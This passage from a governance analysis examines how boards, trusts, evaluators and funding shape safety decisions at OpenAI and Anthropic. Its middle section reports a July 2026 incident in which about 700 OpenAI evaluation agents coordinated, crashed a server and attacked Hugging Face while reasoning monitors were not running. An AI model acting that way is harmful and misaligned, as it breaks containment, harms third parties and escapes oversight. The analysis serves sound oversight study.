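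The restructuring terms gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have at least two directors who sat only on its own board. The paper counted one such director, almost certainly Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, and would attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. If Kolter had not joined the company's board in the meantime, Christiano's appointment brought the number to two about a month before the deadline, so OpenAI appears to have met the requirement. The announcement linked the appointment to the Foundation's commitments to the attorneys general only in general terms and did not mention the deadline.

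Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then evaluated advanced models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains an adviser there but will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it leaves the government without one of its better-known evaluators.

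His committee seat probably matters more than his observer seat, because the committee has a right of approval. Still, two directors cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board. They may contribute most by asking questions that people without a technical background wouldn't think of, and by objecting on the record.

Investors still cannot replace the Foundation's directors, and OpenAI's employees could still threaten to leave. According to the paper, the restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another crisis like the one in 2023. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the directors can now use the committee to hold back a model without dismissing anyone.

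### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has separated ownership from control more elaborately. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, describes its share structure. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits | When it ends |
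|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No | With Class F |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No | When fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes | Converts to Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
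| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No | No end date |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have shares called Class N, but OpenAI's control the whole board, while Anthropic's carry almost no votes.

The trust's power comes from Class T, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' 50.1% lets them choose the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, explains that holders of preferred shares elected one director before the listing. Outside investors therefore seem to have lost the one seat they used to fill.

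The trust's right to elect a majority of directors is no use while it leaves seats empty. In early October 2026, loops counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacancy on the trust's side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. He would have decided whether to delay a model if the six directors had split evenly, even though the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats. Anthropic may have changed the tie-break rule when it listed, but a guardian body with a narrow majority should still fill vacancies quickly.

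Class F is an unusually strong version of a common device, shares with extra votes, which many founders use to keep control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders normally lose votes as they sell or give away those shares, but Anthropic's seven co-founders will not, because their 50.1% comes from a single share that new stock cannot dilute. The seven also have about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company in total, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

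The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control it. If the same rule applies as founders leave, two people could control it once only three remain. When the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and the public shareholders would in effect decide the outcome.

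Amazon and Google have much less formal power. Each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares give them no say in choosing directors. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested another $26 billion through a private placement at the listing. Several of these companies also sell Anthropic chips or computing time, and those contracts may give them more influence than their shares do.

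### What the trust can do with a majority

Under the prospectus, as NDTV Profit explains, the trust can elect and remove Anthropic's Class T directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but those directors could vote four to three to replace him, or to adopt a stricter safety policy, without the founders' agreement. Amodei might remain a director, because the founders fill the other three seats, and his successor would then have to work with him on the board.

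Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. A united group of Class T directors could therefore block either, as could the founders, so each side has something close to a veto over the sale of the company. Training and release decisions don't normally go to the shareholders, so a board majority is enough.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the separate committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its rules on independent directors, which is presumably why an executive can sit on that committee. If the committee also vets candidates for the trust's seats, a founder would influence who supervises the founders, although the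 trust would still make the final choice.

Once Class F ends, the board will become staggered, with only some directors facing election each year. Shareholders would then need several annual meetings to replace the directors they elect. The trust would be much more powerful by then, because Class T has no end date and no group of founders would hold half the remaining votes.

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They elect their own successors. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

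That is a fair description of the trustees' careers, but it may not be a decisive objection, because trustees choose directors and don't have to evaluate models themselves. Bernanke has presumably had more practice than most AI researchers at judging who will stay calm in a crisis. But the trustees do need to recognise whether a board candidate could follow a dispute about a dangerous model, and they will depend on technical advice for that.

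On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would train and deploy AI systems only as fast as it could be confident of their safety. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi had read a more limited commitment in the prospectus, that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down further only if the rest of the industry did. The two are consistent if Amodei meant pauses over particular models and thezvi meant a general slowdown. In either case, the promise gives outsiders no right of control. If Anthropic broke it, the trust could respond only through its directors.

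### Can anyone overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows over time. The designers reasoned that the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful, and would by then have more experience of how the trust worked in practice.

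The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that outsiders cannot tell how strong a check the trust is, because Anthropic had not published its details. On the public evidence, the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. A supermajority threshold of 85% would protect the trustees in most disputes, but a threshold of 60% might not if a few large investors could easily reach it together.

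When loops read the charter in force before the listing, it contained no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026.

After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees seem to do so through Class E, which lets them vote on limited matters, with votes that depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the trust can still be overruled after the listing, but the founders and employees now hold the power that the 2023 design gave to stockholders in general. It is less clear how large a vote they need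 and whether outside shareholders have a say.

Founders and employees may be better judges of the trust than investors would be, because they know the models and because employees who have pledged their shares to charity gain less personally from a higher share price. But the trust exists partly to check the founders. If it tried to have Dario Amodei dismissed, he could appeal to his co-founders and staff. They would resemble the coalition that restored Altman in 2023, but they would also have formal votes.

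The employees could also take the trust's side. In thezvi's view the founders need the employees, so the trust's decision would stand if the staff refused to back the founders. A vote is a more orderly way to settle such a dispute than a threat to resign, and it lets employees oppose their chief executive without leaving their jobs. The outcome would depend heavily on what the employees knew when they voted.

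### Guardians who do too little or too much

Critics usually complain that guardian bodies do too little, because guardians have no financial reason to fight for the mission and face steady pressure from founders, investors and staff who own shares. The paper that EIN Presswire summarises accepts this but argues that guardians may also do too much, because they don't answer to the people whose money they put at risk. It names this danger after the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

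When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several US states sold their investments in Unilever, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

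The directors did not get what they wanted either. They considered sales of Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls inconsistent with their mission, but their actions led Unilever in 2022 to give the licensee everything it needed to sell there permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025.

The paper's other example is OpenAI in 2023, where the guardians nearly wiped out the investors and then lost their seats. The researchers whom the paper describes as reportedly the most safety-oriented, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies, which may have made OpenAI less safe. The paper finds only three companies whose guardians could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians of the first two were fully insulated from investors, and both arrangements ended in a crisis.

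Both cases ended in failure, but two is a tiny sample and the cases are quite different. Ben & Jerry's directors worked with Unilever for about twenty years before the quarrel that made them famous, and any disputes they settled sensibly in private would not appear in the evidence. Unilever's success in getting round them also suggests that they had less power than the word "override" implies. They could announce the end of a licence but could not stop the parent company from granting a better one. Their having too little control seems at least as likely an explanation for the failure as their having too much.

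OpenAI's investors faced the threat of disaster for four days, but the company survived and its value has since risen enormously. The claim that OpenAI became less safe is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows what it would have done under a different chief executive, and researchers leave laboratories for many reasons. The committee has since formally requested a delay twice, apparently without provoking a revolt, which is slight evidence against the claim.

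The paper's preferred remedy is a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a supermajority end the trust and remove its directors. The paper predicts that this power will deter Anthropic's trustees from doing too much, and will let investors remove them if it doesn't. It gives the switch as the main reason a crisis of this kind is much less likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

The threat of removal deters good interventions as well as bad ones. Suppose a pause would cost shareholders $100 billion and prevent $300 billion of expected harm, of which shareholders would have suffered only $10 billion. The pause would be worth it for the world as a whole, but shareholders would be $90 billion better off if they replaced the trustees and cancelled it. The power to replace trustees works well when they have made a mistake, but badly when most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

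Anthropic's defenders can partly justify the limits on the trustees' independence. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted directors with incentives to balance shareholders' interests against the public's when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. Complete insulation would have made the trustees' mistakes very hard to correct. The designers called the trust a modest experiment, and investors might not have accepted one that nobody could end.

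The compromise would be better if a vote to remove the trustees took effect only after a delay of, say, 90 days, and any pause stayed in force until then. Shareholders could still correct a persistent error but couldn't cancel a pause during an emergency. The listing also complicates the paper's case for the switch. If the founders and employees now hold the switch, as thezvi believes, outside investors can no longer count on it to protect their money.

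### Proposals for boards

The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen have proposed a mandatory safety committee on the boards of AI companies. A similar idea has some political backing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

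A board safety committee gives its members the job of asking about safety. Without one, a board with a full agenda may spend only a few minutes on a dangerous capability. But the committee normally gets its authority from the full board, which can overrule it, replace its members or abolish it. If the chief executive dominates the board, the committee will probably not be much more willing than the other directors to object.

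A legal requirement would at least prevent the board from abolishing the committee. The accord is not legally binding, so a signatory that dropped its committee would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. OpenAI instead protects its committee by placing it under the Foundation's board, where the company's directors cannot dissolve it. The overlap between the two boards weakens this protection, which is one reason the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board matter.

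What such a committee can do depends on details that a law or accord will not settle just by requiring one. A committee that can only advise is little more than an observer. To have real influence, it would need the right to approve releases and large training runs, its own budget for tests, and members whom the chief executive cannot remove. At Google DeepMind, it also matters where the committee sits. A committee of Alphabet's board would sit with the sole owner, but it would have many other businesses to consider and might learn of a model late. A committee inside the laboratory would learn earlier, but Alphabet could overrule it.

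The events at OpenAI in November 2023 support Weiss's doubts about how much leverage guardian bodies have, since OpenAI's guardians had nearly complete formal control and lost within a week. If Weiss is right, a safety-minded sponsor should care most about who gets board seats in the early funding rounds, when a modest investment can still buy one. It could back founders who already want outside checks, and ask that the safety policy not be weakened without its director's consent.

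That approach avoids the clash between guardians and owners, because the owners want the safeguards. Its weakness is that owners change. Later investors bring much larger sums and can ask for new terms, and an early sponsor's single seat may disappear when the company goes public, as the preferred shareholders' seat at Anthropic seems to have done. To keep the seat, a sponsor would need a right to it that continues after the company goes public, and founders will be reluctant to grant that to someone whose money they may no longer need.

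## Technical leads, reviewers and access to information

A sponsor with a board seat may find that important choices are largely settled before they reach the board. When directors vote on releasing a model, most of what they know about it comes from a report. Someone on the staff chose the tests, decided which odd results to discuss and wrote the conclusion. Few directors have the time or training to redo that work, so they usually accept it.

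### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published a model of how access to information affects who controls decisions. The holder of formal authority (here, a board) must choose among several projects whose consequences are hard to see. A subordinate (here, the technical lead) can investigate the projects and propose one. The board learns enough to choose with probability E, and the lead independently does so with probability e.

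An informed board picks the project it prefers. If only the lead is informed, the board accepts the lead's proposal. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead, because some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The lead therefore settles the decision when the board is uninformed and the lead is informed, which has probability (1 − E)e.

| Illustrative values | Board settles it | Lead settles it | Neither is informed |
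|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.7 | 60% | 28% | 12% |

With E at 0.2 and e at 0.9, the lead settles 72% of the decisions that formally belong to the board. Raising E to 0.6 cuts this to 36% without changing anyone's legal rights.

The last row of the table shows a possible drawback. In the model, investigating takes effort, and a lead who expects the board to decide anyway has less reason to investigate. If e falls to 0.7 as a result, neither side is informed 12% of the time, which is worse than under the inattentive board. This effect is probably weaker for safety staff, who tend to care about the answer for its own sake, but a board that ignores its head of safety is likely to get less thorough reports over time.

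The model also assumes that the two sides' interests overlap enough for an uninformed board to gain, on average, by following an informed lead. Suppose nine in ten of the releases a lead recommends are worth 10 each to the board, and the tenth is worth −50. Following the lead is then worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per release, so the board should follow. If the bad release is worth −100 instead, the average falls to −1, and the board should refuse until it knows more. Deferring to a lead who is usually right is therefore sensible for most products but can be a mistake for a dangerous one.

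An AI laboratory differs from the model in two ways. In the model, nothing goes ahead when nobody is informed, but in a laboratory, a training run or evaluation that has already started continues. The board's information is also independent of the lead's in the model, whereas a laboratory's board gets most of its information from the lead. Directors could read every page they receive and still have a low E if the lead ran the wrong tests.

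### Choosing, dismissing and paying the lead

A sponsor that can't judge models itself may prefer to have a say in who does. The right to nominate a head of safety is stronger than the right to confirm one. If the chief executive nominates, a sponsor that can only confirm can reject weak candidates but can't propose an excellent, awkward one whom the chief executive left off the list.

Once a head of safety is appointed, the power to dismiss them matters more than the power to appoint. A head of safety whom the chief executive can remove at a month's notice will think about that before opposing a launch. Requiring the board or a guardian body to consent to the dismissal would help, but it would also protect a head of safety who is bad at the job. One compromise is to let the chief executive suspend the head of safety immediately, then have the board hear from both and decide within 30 days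 whether to dismiss.

The lead's reporting line affects what the board hears. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the directors hear bad news only through the person whose project it would delay. Giving the head of safety a right to meet the directors without the chief executive present would take little effort, and it would be sensible for the governments behind EFAI to settle this when they choose the laboratory's leaders.

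Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person who challenges a decision to have pay and promotion that don't depend on the decision going through. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. An AI laboratory could copy the managers and budget fairly easily, but making pay independent would be harder. Almost nobody at a laboratory that pays its staff in shares meets that standard, since a successful release makes the shares more valuable, and cash salaries large enough to replace the shares would be expensive.

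These rights don't prevent people from leaving. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's then head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. His reasons may have been unrelated to safety. A sponsor could still ask that any departing safety lead speak privately to the directors.

### OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's officer

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advises the company's leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation.

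Anthropic has relied on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy in force before the February 2026 rewrite, the officer and the chief executive together made the final judgement on whether a model was close to a dangerous threshold and on related questions about release. The officer had formal authority as well as information, whereas OpenAI's group had only the information. The rewrite may have changed the officer's role.

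A group can catch one member's mistakes, but each member may assume that somebody else has checked the details. With a single officer, it is clear who is accountable for the decision. In 2024 Anthropic gave this role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to dismiss and knows the models well, so his objection would carry weight. However, he was also reviewing research that he helped to lead, at a company in which he had a very large stake.

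### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's handling of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of staff making a safety decision. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's reports, a conference talk and press coverage.

| Date (2026) | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance |
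| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
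| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models had done it |

OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were behind the attack until about a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

On 27 June the responders in effect decided that the evaluation would continue, though perhaps nobody thought of it as a decision. Continuing was the default, so they did not need to win a vote or persuade a director.

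According to Not For Private Gain, the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, and the responders' advice may have been reasonable given the alerts they had that day. Resuming on 7 July is harder to defend, because the same agents had already brought down a server.

The staff were also poorly informed. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that several people each knew part of what was happening. In the model's terms, e was low as well as E. A sponsor entitled to monthly safety reports would probably have received one that mentioned nothing alarming.

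A better information right would cover events as well as conclusions. The contract could require staff to tell the committee within 48 hours whenever an agent accesses a network it should not, whether or not they think it matters. The committee would receive many routine notices, but a third one about the same evaluation might prompt it to ask questions.

OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures. If nobody did, OpenAI needs a duty to report such failures to the committee. If the committee knew in June and accepted the responders' advice, a duty to report would change nothing, and the committee needs people who can question that advice.

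California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the case could force the company to produce records of what the committee heard. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and OpenAI will presumably contest them.

### The committee's staff

The committee has wide powers over safety, but its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people for its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in the Musk trial about staff for AI safety research. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

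The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need about 146 working days to read them. Any committee member will therefore depend on a summary from staff, and whoever writes it has much of the real authority. Paul Christiano's arrival should raise the committee's E, since he knows what to ask for, but he can't read all the logs alone.

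OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the company to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge. The contract that implements this isn't public. People on the company's payroll may hesitate to embarrass it, so the committee would do better with investigators the nonprofit hires itself. Five of them at $1 million a year each would cost 0.5% of the $1 billion the nonprofit planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants.

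### Embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers can bring a board information that doesn't pass through the technical lead. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which reviewers cannot learn from the model alone.

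On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators inside Anthropic the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company said it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge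 in public. In METR's earlier review of several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had to approve any disclosure of non-public information.

Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of evidence. On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in the report that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That worry is plausible, and perhaps even a safety argument, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

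The access did reveal that Anthropic's public report was less precise than a confidential version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public report, published in August, said AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly but had not doubled its speed. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but many readers would have pictured a figure well below two, and a board that saw only that wording could have made the same mistake.

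OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests.

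| Reviewer | Laboratory | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, selected models and records |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run in the first phase |
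| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

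These rules would have seriously hampered an outside assessor in June. The most useful person to meet would have been the employee who knew that related incidents had been happening for a while, and that person may not have wanted OpenAI to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, because an employee without Slack who could talk only to approved colleagues would not get much done.

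The laboratories choose their reviewers, which gives a reviewer who hopes to return a reason to soften criticism. Financial ties add to the problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations and has also run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding, which would avoid the conflict but limit the work to what donors will pay for. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

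None of these arrangements, as the companies have described them, lets a reviewer stop a training run, an evaluation or a release. Reviewers exert influence by publishing, which takes weeks, and by persuading staff. An easy improvement would be to send their unredacted findings to the guardian body. Anthropic redacts evidence because rivals could use it, but that concern doesn't apply to the trustees, who aren't building a rival model.

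### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who proposed a body that would test the most powerful systems before release and expected the industry to provide most of its money.

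In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a joint safety group, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group does not seem to have launched yet. Stan (2026) uses its tentative name in the title *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and expects the group to set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and to certify outside auditors. The companies have not set out any enforcement powers for it.

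Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned AI safety organisation on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and firms that deal with the public generally must belong to it to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. The AI plan has neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor, so a laboratory that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. The companies had first sought federal involvement, but according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

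The same article lists Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Christiano as possible scientific advisers, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both are well qualified, but the body they would advise certifies organisations like Barnes's and sets standards for OpenAI, whose nonprofit has Christiano on its board. There may be too few experts for such a body to avoid these overlaps entirely.

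The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. It did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A body that three large companies fund and design could easily set requirements that only large companies can afford. But certified auditors would be useful to a sponsor, who could choose a reviewer from a list the laboratory did not write, provided the authority does not let its founders keep critics off that list.

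### Named owners, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more demanding arrangement, in which each consequential decision has a named, senior owner. Before anyone acted on the decision, a record would set out who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether the decision could still be undone. If things went badly, a review would judge both the outcome and whether the owner had handled the evidence and warnings properly.

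This might have helped on 27 June. An engineer who had to sign a statement that the evaluation could safely continue would perhaps have asked a colleague what the agents were doing. But someone first has to recognise that they are making a decision, and letting a test continue overnight doesn't feel like one. A laboratory that recorded every such moment would have too many records to manage. Routine renewal might work better. The paper suggests that every agent have a named owner and an expiry date, so that it stops unless someone renews it. If the same rule applied to risky evaluations, someone would have to choose to continue them.

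Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious, or cautious about the wrong things. In the paper's example, surgeons keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a lead in a laboratory might avoid running a test because the result would need a signature. Judging the process instead of the outcome reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The supervisor proposed in the paper would be a team inside the laboratory with an employee's access and the authority to stop certain actions. All the participating laboratories would pay into a fund for it, so that none pays its own supervisor directly, and the person with the authority to stop actions would not report to the chief executive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this gives some formal authority to people who are likely to be well informed (a high E), so they have less need to follow the technical lead.

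The list of actions that the supervisor could stop is incomplete. It covers starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability, and allowing agents to operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). The paper cites the July attack as evidence that agents outside a sandbox are dangerous. But nobody at OpenAI allowed the agents out, so a supervisor would have had no such decision to block. The decision that mattered was to resume the evaluations on 7 July, and a supervisor could have blocked it only if the list also made a containment failure a trigger.

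A supervisor might also fail to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss regulator had worried for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also concede that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, so they think the arrangement will eventually need a law.

The last proposal is that laboratories publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. After two years, the laboratory has built six models and the team has checked three. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end two months after the next model was finished. Adding reviewers would reduce that delay only if it shortened each review.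 Otherwise, the laboratory has to wait for the results or proceed without them.

The paper proposes that each laboratory announce in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step, and then let the public see whether it waited. It does not claim that checking must be faster than building. Laboratories could game the figures by starting to time the building work late or by defining a review narrowly, so the paper proposes that the supervisor time both building and checking.

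Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in laboratories adopting it. The paper offers no evidence that the whole package works, only examples of older institutions that resemble parts of it. Still, a laboratory could publish named owners and the two times as soon as next month without anyone's permission, and a sponsor could easily ask for both. The stop authority would be worth more, but the laboratory would have to give up some control to grant it.

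## Money, computing power and the conditions attached

A sponsor with no veto or board seat can still influence a laboratory's safety decisions if the laboratory needs its money, because it can make one of the options more expensive. The sponsor might control the annual budget, tie payments to milestones, supply the computing power or threaten to leave.

### Budgets and milestones

Suppose a laboratory proposes to spend $900 million on training next year and $100 million on safety tests. A sponsor that can approve or reject each item can halve the spending on tests without voting on a model. If the sponsor can only accept or reject the year's budget as a whole, it has to threaten to reject all of it to change one item, and the laboratory is less likely to believe that threat.

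Budget approval is also slow. A laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in July is working to a budget that its sponsors approved months earlier. Spending decisions made between approvals may therefore matter more, especially whether the chief executive can move money from tests to training during the year. The sponsors also need a rule for years when they can't agree on a budget. A sensible one would continue tests and monitoring at last year's level but hold back new training runs. If all spending stopped, monitoring could end while agents were still running.

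Milestone payments put more pressure on a particular decision because they have a deadline. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory gets a worrying test result just before a release. Two more months of testing would cost it $50 million and push the release past 30 June, the deadline for a $400 million payment from a sponsor. The milestone raises the total cost of the delay to $450 million without changing how dangerous the model is.

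Suppose also that releasing a flawed model would cost the laboratory $2 billion, and that the extra tests would certainly catch the flaw. The laboratory saves money by waiting if the chance of a flaw is above 50 ÷ 2,000, or 2.5%. With the milestone, the chance has to be above 450 ÷ 2,000, or 22.5%.

| Illustrative contract | Cost of a two-month delay | Waiting pays if the chance of a flaw exceeds |
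|---|---|---|
| No milestone | $50 million | 2.5% |
| Milestone with a fixed date | $450 million | 22.5% |
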